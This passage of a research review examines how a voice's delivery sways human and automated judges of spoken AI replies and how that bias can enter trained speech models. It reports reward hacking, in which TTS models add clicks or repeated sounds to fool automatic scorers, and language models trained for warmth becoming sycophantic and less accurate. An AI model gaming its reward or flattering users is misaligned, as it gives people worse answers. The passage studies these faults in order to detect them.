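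There is better evidence that listening changed some preferences. A statistical model fitted the data significantly better when it let the effect of listening vary between prompts, and the standard deviation of that effect was 12.9 points. In a rough calculation, the gap between the two replies typically differed by 13 points between readers and listeners, while the scatter of individual ratings alone would produce a typical difference of about 9. But some of this variation may come from prompts where both groups favoured the same reply and readers favoured it more strongly.

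The winner changed on 68% of the 40 prompts that made sense only in light of the previous turn, compared with 35% of the others. Noise can pull agreement down towards 50% but not below it, so some of the reversals on these 40 prompts may be real, but the sample is too small to be sure.

The three largest reversals show how listening can both hide and expose faults:

- **A fact about fish.** The user asked for one interesting fact. Readers preferred a reply that gave three, but listeners preferred the reply that gave one.
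- **A wrestling story.** The user asked for a six-month storyline. One reply told a richer story but crowned the champion after three months and broke off partway. Readers scored it 45 and listeners scored it 90.
- **A film recommendation.** One reply ended with a stretch of invented dialogue. Readers mostly skipped over it and scored the reply 68. Listeners had to sit through it and gave the reply 34.

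The wrestling story comes closest to a misjudged answer, since listeners seem to have missed or forgiven a clear failure to follow the request. But in each of the three cases, both replies had the same voice, so a preference for one voice over another can't explain the reversals.

### When the audio score and the content score rise together

Content scores rose 7.8 points with each standard deviation of audio score, which looks like more direct evidence of a halo effect. They rose only 3.3 points with each standard deviation of reply length, so perceived sound was more than twice as strong a predictor as length, a well-known source of bias in written comparisons.

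A few extra points for pleasant sound could change a listener's vote more easily than a reader's. When listeners chose a winner, the median gap between their two content scores was 20 points, compared with 34 for readers.

But Broukhim and colleagues used one voice for every reply in this part of the study and replaced clips that had audible faults, so much of the variation in audio scores must have come from the listeners. Some may have scored the audio generously because they liked the answer, and others may have moved both sliders up or down together. Researchers could rule out these explanations by predicting a listener's content scores from other people's ratings of the same audio.

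### Three more voices

The researchers then played 30 of the prompts to 48 new listeners in one of three other voices. The table shows the average gap between two content scores when a rater chose a winner, and how many points a reply gained for each standard deviation of extra length. All figures are for the same 30 prompts.

| Format or voice | Raters | Average gap | Points for extra length |
|---|---|---|---|
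| Text | 46 | 41.4 | 5.3 |
| Kokoro "af_heart" | 46 | 29.3 | 4.7 |
| Kokoro "am_michael" | 15 | 28.1 | 1.8 |
| Chatterbox default | 16 | 36.7 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-TTS "Serena" | 17 | 26.1 | 3.0 |

Listeners who heard Chatterbox, the most expressive voice, scored the two replies further apart than other listeners did, and almost as far apart as readers did. A lively voice may help people notice differences between answers, perhaps because it holds their attention. If it had only made every answer seem better, both scores would have risen and the gap would have stayed the same.

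This explanation is tentative. The difference between Chatterbox and "af_heart" was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The two voices also differ in speech software, speaker and pace. A wider gap doesn't show that listeners judged the answers more accurately, because they favored longer answers more with Chatterbox than with any other voice and may have been responding to length rather than quality.

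The comparison of voices focuses on gaps, so it doesn't directly show whether average content scores rose or fell. Gemini 3.6 Flash, an AI model that can process audio, rated the same clips, and its ratings give an indirect clue. Its scores exceeded the listeners' by 3.5 points for "af_heart", 1.1 for Chatterbox and 9.5 for "Serena". If the model scored the words alike in every voice, people rated them about 2 points higher in Chatterbox and about 6 points lower in "Serena" than in "af_heart".

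Listeners also rated the audio of "Serena" 18.5 points lower than that of "af_heart", so a disliked voice may have lowered their opinion of the answers. This would fit the experiments on echo and cheap microphones. But Gemini also processed the audio, and the voices may have affected its output differently.

### Words that suit listening

Some answers work less well aloud because of how they are written, no matter how good the voice is. Cho and colleagues showed this two years earlier in *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, using 80 replies from GPT-4. Three people rated the written version of each reply and three rated the spoken version, on scales from 0 to 2.

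| Quality | Read | Heard |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Helpfulness | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Correctness | 1.97 | 1.99 |
| Right amount of information | 1.72 | 1.59 |
| Right length | 1.70 | 1.44 |
| Ease of understanding | 1.84 | 1.77 |

The first three rows show no significant difference, so hearing a reply apparently did not make it seem more correct. But almost every answer had already received the top score in writing, so a voice could not have raised those scores. The answers also contained too few errors to test whether people miss more of them when listening.

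The last three rows did differ significantly. Most of the lower scores for length and information came from people who thought the reply contained too much. Cho and colleagues then wrote instructions for GPT-4 that drew on advice for radio journalists, such as using simple sentences and avoiding tongue twisters. The instructions cut the average reply from 182 words to about 40. Listeners preferred the new replies or called a tie in 88% of comparisons.

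Listeners who vote for the shorter reply are judging its content, which is reasonable when they can't skim. Broukhim and colleagues found that listeners still scored longer replies higher, but by a smaller margin than readers did.

### When the advice may be wrong

Misjudging an answer matters most when the answer is inaccurate. In *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, Gaiser and Utz (2024) ran two experiments on search results from smart speakers, varying whether the information was accurate and whether people heard or read it. People found the results more credible when they heard them. They also found accurate results more credible than inaccurate ones, but this difference was smaller when they listened.

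The smaller difference is more worrying than the general increase in credibility, because it suggests that listeners were worse at telling good information from bad. Utz suggests this is because people in conversation normally assume that what they hear is true and don't ask for sources, and because inconsistencies are easier to spot in a text they can reread.

Speech may also influence what people choose. Stanford's business school describes studies in which people either heard or read the same recommendations for products such as beer and blenders, and the spoken ones had more influence. Like the work on smart speakers, these studies compare speech with text, so they don't show that one voice is more persuasive than another.

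Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) compared an expressive voice with a flat, machine-like one in *What's the Difference?*. In each of eight cases, 81 participants read a description of symptoms and picked one of three diagnoses. They then heard advice that either confirmed or contradicted their choice, and chose again. They heard the advice in the expressive voice for half of the cases and in the flat voice for the other half.

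People rated the expressive voice as warmer and more trustworthy, but not as more competent. They changed their diagnosis in 46% of cases when the advice contradicted them and in 1% when it agreed. The voice did not significantly affect either rate, or how much agreement raised their confidence. Similarly, in the investment game, a cheerful voice raised trust ratings but did not change behaviour.

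A modest effect on decisions could still exist. In the fitted model, the odds of giving in to contradicting advice were about 16% higher with the expressive voice, a difference that chance could easily produce in a study of this size. Participants also found both voices fairly artificial. The expressive voice included hesitations such as "ähm", which can make a speaker sound less sure and may have offset the benefit of warmth. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite an experiment by Dubiel and colleagues in which the quality of a synthetic voice influenced people's choices between identical options.

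The study does not test meaning (b), because the researchers never scored whether the diagnoses were correct. It shows how people respond to advice that disagrees with them, which is not necessarily wrong.

### Do people prefer the agents that succeed?

The preference votes and success rates in the Speech Agent Arena offer a rough check under realistic conditions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, AI judges use the transcript and the log of the agent's actions to decide whether a booking or order went through, so a pleasant voice can't directly improve an agent's success rate.

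These are the six most preferred systems in the December 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*:

| System | Preference score | Tasks completed | Seconds before it speaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Minimal | 1078 | 74.1% | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live High | 1063 | 73.1% | 2.99 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 1063 | 94.6% | 1.18 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 1062 | 94.8% | 0.81 |
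| Phonic 1.1 | 1051 | 93.0% | 0.80 |
| Phonic 1 | 1014 | 93.8% | 0.61 |

These six include the four most successful systems in the arena. The other two are versions of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which fail about a quarter of their tasks. One of them takes three seconds to start speaking in Artificial Analysis' speed test, so its popularity probably doesn't come from quick responses.

Across the 25 systems with both figures, the rank correlation between preference and success is about 0.42, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. With so few systems, the true value could be anywhere from near zero to about 0.7. Leaving out the two Gemini 3.1 versions raises the correlation to 0.68. Removing the cases that fit worst always raises a correlation, but the change does show that much of the mismatch comes from one model. Callers tend to prefer agents that complete the task, with some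 striking exceptions.

Averages for whole systems can't show why callers made those exceptions. It would be more informative to take the rounds in which only one agent completed the task and count how often the caller preferred the agent that failed. Artificial Analysis also asks callers diagnostic questions after each round. If these covered both how the agent sounded and whether the caller believed the task was complete, they could separate callers who wrongly thought the agent had succeeded from those who knew it had failed and still enjoyed the call more.

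### The missing experiment

Asking separate questions about content and delivery helps, but it can't show whether delivery affects content scores if the two vary together. In *MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025), people compared spoken replies on meaning in one set of dialogues and on the handling of tone and emotion in another. The two rankings of ten models and a set of human recordings were nearly the same, with a rank correlation of about 0.91. The better models may be better at both, or a good voice may have improved the ratings for meaning, and the votes fit either explanation.

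To separate the two, an experimenter would have to cross accuracy with delivery. For each question, the experimenter would write a correct answer and a version with one factual error, then record both in a warm voice and a flat one. Each listener would hear only one of the four recordings for any question and rate its accuracy. Suppose the average ratings came out like this:

| | Flat voice | Warm voice |
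|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 80 | 84 |
| Wrong answer | 40 | 54 |

In these invented results, the warm voice makes both answers seem more accurate, which would establish meaning (b). It also shrinks the gap between the right and wrong answers' ratings from 40 points to 30, so listeners have become worse at noticing errors. If warmth had raised both ratings equally, listeners would be too generous but no worse at telling the answers apart.

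To keep the choice from influencing the accuracy ratings, a separate group of listeners would hear pairs of these recordings and say which assistant they would rather use. If they preferred the warm voice but the accuracy ratings were similar for both voices, the experiment would support only meaning (a), a liking for the voice. The most revealing pair would be a wrong answer in a warm voice and a correct answer in a flat one.

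The experiment would need about 1,800 accuracy ratings, slightly fewer than the 1,840 ratings that Broukhim and colleagues' listeners provided. Those listeners' ratings had a residual standard deviation of about 19 points on the subset of prompts for which the paper reports it. With that much scatter, about 450 ratings for each of the four combinations would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in the difference between ratings of right and wrong answers.

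This estimate ignores differences between voices and between questions, which would raise the number. The experimenter would need several warm and several flat voices, all equally easy to understand, so that the result didn't depend on one appealing speaker. The experimenter would also need to choose errors that only some listeners would notice, because the voice can't make a difference if everyone notices an error or nobody could.

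## How does a preference for delivery pass into a trained speech model?

Listeners' votes can train a model to sound better instead of answering better, even if the listeners judge the answers correctly. If they choose a less accurate reply only because it is nicer to listen to, the reward model learns to score similar replies higher. Whether this makes the speech model less accurate depends on what the rated pairs compare, how much the answers differ, and how the training algorithm divides the credit between words and sound.

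### What each kind of preference data can confuse

When both clips in a pair contain the same words, listeners can't prefer one for giving a better answer. For *SpeechJudge*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 99,000 such pairs, using six TTS systems to read sentences in Chinese, English or a mix of both. Over two months, 69 annotators marked whether the text was read correctly in each clip and rated which clip in each pair sounded more natural.

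The rating instructions described natural intonation as "expressive, not flat or mechanical", so their definition of naturalness already favoured lively speech. A reward model trained on these ratings will therefore probably score expressive voices higher, even where a plain one would suit the situation better.

Reading errors also affected the naturalness ratings, a halo effect in which the accuracy of the words changed the judgment of the delivery rather than the other way round. Annotators tended to prefer a clip that was much easier to understand, and this could outweigh subtler differences in how natural the clips sounded. After dropping ties, which left 79,000 pairs, Zhang and colleagues therefore kept only the 44,000 in which the two clips' word error rates differed by less than 12 percentage points.

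The data also reflect the tastes of the annotators, most of whom were native Mandarin speakers. Excluding ties, two randomly chosen annotators agreed on 74% of pairs in ordinary Chinese speech but only 62% in ordinary English. A developer who used the data to train an English voice would be fitting it mostly to the preferences of second-language listeners.

A developer can also score delivery directly. In *Decoding the Ear*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) built DeEAR, which rates the expressiveness of a single clip from 0 to 100 by combining scores for emotional intensity, prosody and spontaneity. They fitted a model to combine the three scores, using 480 clips that three people had rated for overall expressiveness. On new clips, DeEAR's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with listeners' ratings.

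DeEAR does not measure content, so a developer who used it as the only reward would not penalise wrong answers. A higher score also always counts as better, so DeEAR can't show that a voice is too excited for the occasion, which is the error in meaning (c). Lin and colleagues use "emotional intensity" to mean how aroused the speaker sounds, so the score rewards excitement more directly than warmth.

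A single vote between two whole replies leaves the most room for confusing what a reply says with how it sounds. Splitting the reward into parts doesn't help if one part still combines words and voice. Lu and colleagues use one reward for colloquial style and another that covers the adequacy of the content, the coherence of the dialogue and the naturalness of the speech together.

Companies now sell listener ratings for training. Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (2026) presents a benchmark by the voice company Hume, built on more than a million ratings. Hume offers the same platform to laboratories that want preference data for reinforcement learning. It advises against using a single overall score. In its text-to-speech tests, no system ranked in the top five for all eight groups of abilities.

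### One score for words and sound

A small model shows what happens to the vote. Give each reply a content quality c and a delivery quality d, and suppose that listeners respond to both:

P(A wins) = σ(Δc + bΔd).

Here Δc is A's content minus B's, Δd is the same difference for delivery, and b is how much a unit of delivery counts relative to a unit of content. This is the Bradley–Terry model with each reply's strength equal to c + bd.

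Suppose the weight on delivery, b, is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration. If A is one unit worse in content and three units better in delivery, the sum is −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, and σ(0.5) is about 0.62, so listeners choose the answer with worse content about 62% of the time.

A reward model that fits these votes perfectly learns r = c + bd, up to a constant. Because it predicts the votes correctly, the developer won't find a fault by testing it against more of them. Collecting more votes only makes the estimate of the same sum more precise. The developer goes wrong by treating r as a measure of how good the answers are.

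A developer also can't tell from the votes how much of b is enjoyment of the voice, meaning (a), and how much is misjudgment of the answer, meaning (b), because any mixture of the two that adds up to 0.5 produces the same votes. The developer may reasonably want to keep the enjoyment but has no reason to want the misjudgment.

Some developers explicitly set how much content and delivery count. *EchoChat* (2026), which trains a model for empathetic conversation, gives each reply a content score from 0 to 5 and an audio score of 1 if its tone suits the user's emotional state, or 0 if it doesn't. The reward is a weighted average of the two, after dividing the content score by 5. If the weights were equal, a reply with the worst possible content and the right tone would get 0.5, the same as a reply with perfect content and the wrong tone. If the audio score had a weight of 20%, the right tone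 would be worth 1.25 content points. The developer can at least see and change this trade-off, whereas a listener's vote doesn't show how much tone counted.

### When the answers are nearly equal

Training on a reward works somewhat like repeated selection. Suppose a model produces 16 replies to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest r. Let content and delivery vary independently along bell curves, with standard deviations σ_c and σ_d. The best of 16 draws from a standard bell curve lies 1.77 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the average gains are

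content: 1.77 × σ_c² / √(σ_c² + b²σ_d²)

delivery: 1.77 × bσ_d² / √(σ_c² + b²σ_d²).

The table keeps b at 0.5 and changes only how much the answers vary.

| Spread of content | Spread of delivery | Content gain, choosing on content alone | Content gain, choosing on r | Delivery gain, choosing on r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.77 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 1.64 |

When the spreads are equal, the listeners' preference for delivery reduces the possible improvement in content by about a tenth. When the answers are nearly equal, it reduces that improvement by almost two-thirds, and delivery improves over 12 times as much as content. The listeners are the same in both rows, but when the answers differ little, most votes depend on the voice, so training mostly changes the voice.

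The ratio of delivery gain to content gain is bσ_d²/σ_c². Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift gives the same ratio in this example, because it raises average content by σ_c²/β and average delivery by bσ_d²/β. Halving the spread of content therefore quadruples the ratio.

Which row is closer to real training depends on where the pairs come from. Pairs that compare different voices or systems can differ greatly in delivery, as the large gaps between voices of one system suggest. Replies sampled repeatedly from a single model may not differ as much. Chen and colleagues found in *WavAlign* that such replies often varied least in their sound, so the second row could exaggerate the problem for data of that kind.

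Content still improves in both rows, but by less than it could. Average content falls only if the replies that sound better also tend to be worse answers. Specifically, the correlation ρ between content and delivery must be below −σ_c/(bσ_d). When content and delivery have equal spreads, that limit is −2, which no correlation can reach. With the narrow spread of content, the limit is −0.4, and a correlation of −0.6 would lower content by about 0.09 while raising delivery by 1.63.

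Such a conflict could arise if a model sounded most fluent when giving an easy, general answer and least fluent when reading out drug doses or hedging an uncertain claim. But nobody has shown that real replies conflict this strongly, and the studies described here don't measure b. The numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates of its size.

### Training on listeners' taste in voices

A few hundred preference votes can be enough to change how a speech model sounds. Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, trained a Korean TTS model to sound natural in call-centre conversations. They first tried an automatic reward, based largely on how accurately speech-recognition software could transcribe the model's speech. The software made fewer errors, but the voice became almost monotone.

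They then went back to the original model and used direct preference optimisation in three rounds. In each round, the latest version produced new clips, people judged 200 pairs, and the researchers trained it on those pairs alone. Finally, 27 people cast 596 votes on which of two clips had more natural pitch and flow. The table gives the resulting Elo scores and the percentage of characters that the software transcribed wrongly.

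| Version | Character errors | Preference score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.9% | 1150 |
| Automatic reward | 2.2% | 754 |
| Human pairs, round 1 | 5.8% | 1097 |
| Human pairs, round 2 | 3.6% | 1190 |
| Human pairs, round 3 | 3.3% | 1064 |

The results with the automatic reward clearly show that a model can improve on what its reward measures while getting worse at what the reward leaves out. The evidence for training on the human pairs is weaker than Shin and colleagues suggest. Only the second round beat the original model, by 40 points. Nine systems shared 596 votes, so each took part in only about 130 comparisons, and the lead could easily be due to chance.

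All three versions trained on human pairs produced more transcription errors than the original model, and the first produced twice as many. Shin and colleagues think this version was exploring more varied prosody. This suggests that pursuing a livelier voice can make speech less accurate, but the test used only 50 sentences, and the transcription software may also have made more errors on expressive speech that people would understand.

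By contrast, when Zhang and colleagues trained a small TTS model on their preference pairs, the share of clips that read the text correctly rose from 84% to 91%, and listeners also rated the speech as more natural. Annotators' dislike of misread words may have contributed to the gain in accuracy, even though the researchers had removed the pairs with the largest differences in word errors. Training on a preference for natural delivery evidently doesn't have to make a voice less accurate.

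Both studies measure whether a voice reads a given text correctly. A TTS system gets a fact wrong only if the text is wrong or the system misreads a word. In speech-to-speech models, training can change the words as well as the voice, so it can also make the answer itself worse.

Researchers have trained speech models to sound better without reporting how the training affected their answers. Lin and colleagues used DeEAR to pick about 14,000 highly expressive utterances from existing recordings and trained a speech-to-speech model to imitate them. The model's average expressiveness score rose from 2.0 to 23.4. Nearly all of the gain was in emotion and spontaneity, and prosody barely improved. Listeners judged the trained model more expressive in 78.5% of comparisons and the original in 10%. The researchers report no test of accuracy, although the model learned from the words of the utterances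 as well as their sound.

Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues at Meta included content in the reward (*GSRM*, 2026). Their reward model rates how each reply sounds, uses a transcript to rate qualities such as awareness of context, and combines all the ratings into one score. They used it to train a speech model on 9,200 spoken prompts. Listeners found the trained model more natural in 82% of comparisons and the original in 12%. The listeners also compared tone, pacing and intonation, but not the answers, so the test would not have detected whether the answers had become worse.

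### Faults in the reward that listeners can hear

Reward hacking means gaining a high reward by exploiting faults in the reward itself. *RRPO* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in emotional speech. The reward came from an emotion recogniser, a program that estimates whether a clip sounds happy, sad, angry, surprised or fearful. An existing method called DiffRO calculates how each small change to the speech would change that estimate, and adjusts the TTS model accordingly.

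The TTS model learned to add mouth clicks and harsh bursts on consonants such as "p" and "t". These sounds convinced the recogniser that the speech was emotional. Twenty listeners then rated clips on two five-point scales:

| Version | Emotional expressiveness | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.27 | 3.65 |
| Imitating emotional recordings | 3.52 | 3.72 |
| DiffRO | 3.65 | 3.61 |
| RRPO | 3.78 | 3.81 |

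The average naturalness rating fell only slightly, and the margins of error for the first three versions overlap, although Wang and colleagues call the damage severe. Their method, RRPO, makes the recogniser harder to fool by retraining it with less absolute emotion labels, blended recordings and small deliberate disturbances. With the retrained recogniser, the same kind of training produced speech that listeners rated highest on both scales.

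The damage can be far worse when style is the only thing rewarded. *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (2026) describes a voice trained for role-play. Rewarding style alone produced the best style score, but the character error rate rose above 50% because the voice added meaningless repeated sounds to the ends of its lines. Rewarding accuracy alone cut the error rate to 0.8% but made the speech flat, and listeners rated it 2.3, compared with 3.6 for a version trained on both rewards. *SteerDuplex* (2026), which studies a model that can listen and speak at the same time, similarly reports that rewards used in isolation let the model produce empty speech.

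All of these are faults in automatic scores, so they aren't evidence that listeners' votes are biased. Listeners disliked the results, so an ordinary listening test could expose the problem. If training had exploited listeners' own taste, the problem would be harder to catch, because listeners would approve of the results. The developer would have to test the accuracy of the answers separately.

### Why one reward can harm both words and voice

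The selection example holds only if training can find and strengthen whatever made a reply win. Chen and colleagues show why this often fails when a speech-to-speech model gets one reward for a whole reply. Every token receives the same credit, and the speech tokens far outnumber the text tokens. Most speech tokens had little to do with the result, so the adjustments to them are largely random. Over a long reply, these random changes can add up and disturb the voice.

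Text tokens produce stronger and more consistent adjustments than speech tokens. Since both kinds of token share the model's parameters, a change that improves the wording can make the speech worse. The reward is also less reliable for sound. Chen and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and found that its ratings matched people's more closely for the meaning of replies than for their delivery.

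They compared training on all the tokens with training on the text tokens alone. These are the results for one of their two models, VITA-Audio:

| Training | Knowledge and reasoning | Expressiveness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 2.55 |
| DPO, words and sound | 35.1 | 1.22 |
| DPO, words only | 54.4 | 2.56 |
| Reinforcement learning, words and sound | 55.4 | 2.43 |
| Reinforcement learning, words only | 56.2 | 2.56 |

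Direct preference optimisation on the whole reply badly damaged both the answers and the voice. Reinforcement learning on the whole reply did little harm, and it slightly improved both scores with the other model, Kimi-Audio. The effect of a single reward therefore depends heavily on the training algorithm.

These results complicate the prediction that training on mixed votes will mostly improve the voice. Even if the votes favour better delivery, training may not isolate what made it better, and the voice can get worse.

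Adjusting only the text tokens protects the voice, but it doesn't remove delivery from the reward. The judge in Chen and colleagues' final method still scores the spoken reply, so the wording can be rewarded for how the reply sounded. This only adds noise if sound and wording are unrelated, but if one style of wording tends to come with a more appealing delivery, training would favour that wording whether or not it answers the question better.

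Training on separate preferences for words and sound has so far shown little harm to content. In *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, about 114,600 of the 165,700 pairs use the same words and differ only in audio quality, intelligibility or emotion. Training on the content pairs alone raised an AI judge's average score for the replies from 6.18 to 6.33 out of 10, and training on all the pairs also gave 6.33.

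Delivery got worse instead when the model was trained on everything. The researchers ranked systems by how closely their emotional tone matched that of human speakers, with a lower rank being better. Training on the emotion pairs alone improved the model's average rank from 2.29 to 1.98, but training on everything worsened it to 3.00. The researchers suggest that rewarding content encouraged safe, generic replies with less emotion. Software made all the judgments, so the experiment shows how rewards for content and delivery can conflict, but not how training on listeners' votes would affect the model.

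### Has listener bias made a speech model less accurate?

No published study appears to have traced listeners' bias from their votes to a less accurate speech model. Researchers would have to show that delivery swayed the votes, that the reward model learned to favour that delivery over better content, and that a speech model trained with that reward model gave worse answers than one trained on judgments of content alone. Shin and colleagues come closest, because they trained on human votes and then measured errors, but only errors in reading a fixed text.

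Even for written replies, it is hard to trace how raters' preferences pass into a trained model. One example is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users regardless of the facts, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) discusses. Earlier studies found that some forms of it grew after training on preferences, but most could not tell whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or the combination of the two was responsible.

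The strongest evidence that training for warmth can reduce accuracy also comes from research on text. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style, then trained five language models to imitate the rewritten replies. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to preserve every fact while adding empathy, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings, as shown in the 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*.

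The trained models then answered questions on trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Their error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but the averages for the four kinds of question range from 4.9 to 8.6. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 when the user stated a false belief.

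Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models were about as accurate as the originals or more accurate, so retraining alone probably doesn't explain the errors. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, so a developer who ran only those tests could have missed the problem.

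The study by Ibrahim and colleagues is only an analogy for spoken replies, because the warmth it examined was in the wording. Comforting words can easily become agreement, but a speaker can give an unwelcome correction in a warm voice without changing a word. The models also learned by imitating rewritten text, not from votes or a reward. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who rate replies may reward warmth over correctness, but they offer this as a possible explanation for trade-offs between the two and did not test it.

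How far the analogy applies depends on the kind of system. If a separate TTS component speaks the reply, training that component to sound warmer can't make the language model agree with a false belief. A speech-to-speech model that learns a warm voice might also learn the wording that usually accompanies one. Training on pairs with identical words would not necessarily prevent this. GPT-4o had instructions to keep the facts the same in the warm replies, but the models trained on those replies still made more mistakes.

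## Do automated judges share the listeners' bias?

An audio judge is an audio-capable language model that scores or compares speech in place of human raters. Developers use audio judges mainly because listening takes time. Broukhim and colleagues' listeners spent 136 seconds on each pair of replies, while readers spent 79. The listeners earned $12 an hour, so nine of them cost about $4 per pair, and 100,000 pairs would cost about $400,000. Older programs that predict naturalness are cheap, but they are poor at predicting which agent people would rather talk to.

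A judge usually receives written instructions, the user's request and either one reply to score or two to compare. The developer chooses the form of the input. The safety judges in *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), for instance, score a conversation from its audio, its transcript or both.

### How closely judges agree with people

Early results on speaking style were promising. In *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles*, Chiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had four speech models say 20 sentences in specified ways, such as stressing one word or sobbing. Four people and two audio judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, then rated how well each recording followed the instructions. Two people's ratings correlated at 0.60 on average. Gemini's ratings correlated with a person's at 0.64, and GPT-4o's at only 0.36. For the style of role-played dialogues, people agreed much less with one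 another (0.25), and both judges agreed with people slightly more (0.32 and 0.31).

This doesn't make Gemini a better rater than a person, because the researchers combined five of its answers for each recording, which removes some of the random variation that remains in one person's rating. Agreement with listeners also can't show that a judge is unbiased. If listeners favour lively voices, a judge that agrees with them will favour them too.

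Automated judges can rank systems well without detecting basic features of delivery. In *Audio Judge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) compared the judges' rankings of 13 speech systems with people's. The rank correlation reached 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.85 for GPT-4o. Yet GPT-4o correctly identified the faster of two clips only 47% of the time with a basic prompt, no better than guessing, and at most 64% of the time with better prompts, compared with 78% for people.

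An automated judge can often predict people's votes from the words alone. In *Hearing Between the Lines*, Chandra, Miller and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash pairs of replies that people had already voted on. It predicted the votes 60% of the time from transcripts and 51% from audio, compared with 33% for guessing. Raters also separately labelled how expressive the delivery was. Gemini, judging from audio, matched only 21% of those labels, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The words may have decided many of the votes, although the systems with better answers may also have had better voices.

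Newer judges still disagree with people fairly often. In *DRAMA-Eval* (2026), which compares generated speech with real recordings, the judge's agreement with individual annotators ranged from 65% to 73% across six qualities. The scoring gives half credit when only the judge or only the annotator calls a tie, so a judge that called every pair a tie would score at least 50%.

### Order, length and borrowed labels

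The order of the replies can bias automated judges, as it can people. In the test of speaking rate, GPT-4o picked the second clip as faster in both orders for 49% of pairs. It was more consistent when comparing the content of replies, where about 90% of its choices stayed the same after the order was swapped. The people in Broukhim and colleagues' study also tended to score the second reply slightly higher, whether they were reading or listening.

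All the judges that Manakul and colleagues tested for length bias favoured the longer of two spoken replies when people had rated the written versions as equal. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* compares judges with listeners, using spoken versions of a concise sentence and a wordier one with the same meaning. Judges chose the wordier clip 71% of the time and listeners 55%, counting ties as half. Padding the concise clip with silence did not make it win, so the judges were responding to the extra words and not just to duration. Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro to ignore length and position barely changed its preference, much as a warning barely helped people who rated job candidates.

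In *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, Park, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested six judges on pairs of clips where people had clearly found one more natural. Gemini 3 Flash picked the same position in both orders for 42% of pairs, and chose the more natural clip 69% of the time overall. Qwen3-Omni-Thinking picked the same position every time. Averaging over both orders would remove its bias, but would also turn all its choices into ties, which give no information about which clip is more natural.

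The researchers also gave the judges a recording with a written description that included a wrong emotion label. Five of the six then named the right emotion at most 10% of the time, compared with 13% to 47% from the recording alone. When the wrong label was for the clip's language, four of the six almost always ignored it. Park and colleagues conclude that judges copy a label when they can't check it against the sound. If a developer tells a judge which emotion a voice is meant to express, the judge may therefore repeat that description instead of assessing the voice.

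### When only the user's tone changes

In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama test whether judges change their choice of reply when only the user's tone changes. For the single-turn test, they synthesise a neutrally worded utterance in two tones, such as angry and sad, and give the judge one version at a time with the same two replies. A judge that relies only on the words picks the same reply both times and scores 50%.

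The multi-turn test uses conversations of about ten turns. The user starts to sound frustrated at one of two points, and the transcript is the same either way. The right reply addresses whatever went wrong just before the user's tone changed.

The table shows scores for people and judges instructed to attend to the user's emotion. In the easier matching version, the judge receives both recordings and both replies at once and has to match each reply to its recording.

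| Rater | Single turn | Multi-turn | Single turn, matching | Multi-turn, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (median) | 63% | 90% | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65% | 52% | 91% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 55% | 86% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 59% | 53% | 83% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 49% | 56% | 52% |

Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as people on single turns, but the seven students scored only 54% to 72%, while one of the paper's authors scored 100%. Either the synthetic emotions were hard to recognise or people disagreed about which reply suited each emotion. The multi-turn results are stronger evidence against the judges, because all five people scored at least 87% and no judge exceeded 55%.

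The matching scores show that the Gemini models can often detect the difference in tone when they compare two versions. In ordinary use, a user says something only once, so the models have no second version to compare.

To find out where judges go wrong, the researchers added two simpler questions about each item. One asked the judge to name the user's emotion from the recording. The other stated the emotion in writing and asked for the right reply. A judge may answer both correctly but still fail to combine the two steps when it has to pick a reply from the audio.

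Gemini 3 Pro often did this. On single turns where it answered both questions correctly, it still chose the wrong reply 26% of the time. A judge would have about that error rate if it used the tone on half of those items and guessed on the rest, since a guess is wrong half the time. GPT-4o more often failed to recognise the emotion. Gemini 3 Pro got all three parts right on only 31% of multi-turn items, but these required it to name the user's emotion at every turn. Single-turn errors followed a similar pattern when human recordings replaced the synthetic users.

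### Do judges favour a happier voice?

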